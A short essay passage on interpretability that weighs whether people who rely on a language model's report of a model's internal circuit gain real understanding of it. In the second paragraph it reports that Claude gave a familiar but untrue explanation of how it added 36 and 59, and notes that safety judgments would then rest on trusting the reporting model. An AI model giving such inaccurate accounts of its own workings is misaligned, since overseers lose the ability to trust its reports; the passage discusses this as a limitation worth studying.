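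If the report passes such tests, the result can reasonably be called human understanding. People learn most of what they know about complicated systems from others, and a student can understand the circulation of the blood without having done the dissections. A person who can use the report to predict the effects of interventions and find inputs on which the model fails has gained the abilities that made reading the circuit worthwhile. Delegating the reading may also be the only practical option for long responses, since an expert needs an hour or two to read the graph for one token.

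The argument against this is that the person may understand only the report and not the circuit. They might be able to repeat that the model finds the state and then its capital, but have to ask the language model again whenever a new prompt doesn't fit. They may also be unable to tell whether the report leaves out something important. Language models can easily give a familiar explanation instead of the true one, as Claude did when it said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. This matters especially when people read a circuit to decide whether an AI system is safe, because they would need a separate reason to trust the language model that reads it for them.

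Both sides could accept that the answer depends on how much the person can do without further help. If a circuit has an accurate explanation of a page or two, a language model can find it and a person can learn it. If every accurate explanation runs to thousands of pages, the language model might still make correct predictions from the circuit, and the person could test and use them. But the person would be relying on the model's predictions without understanding the circuit.
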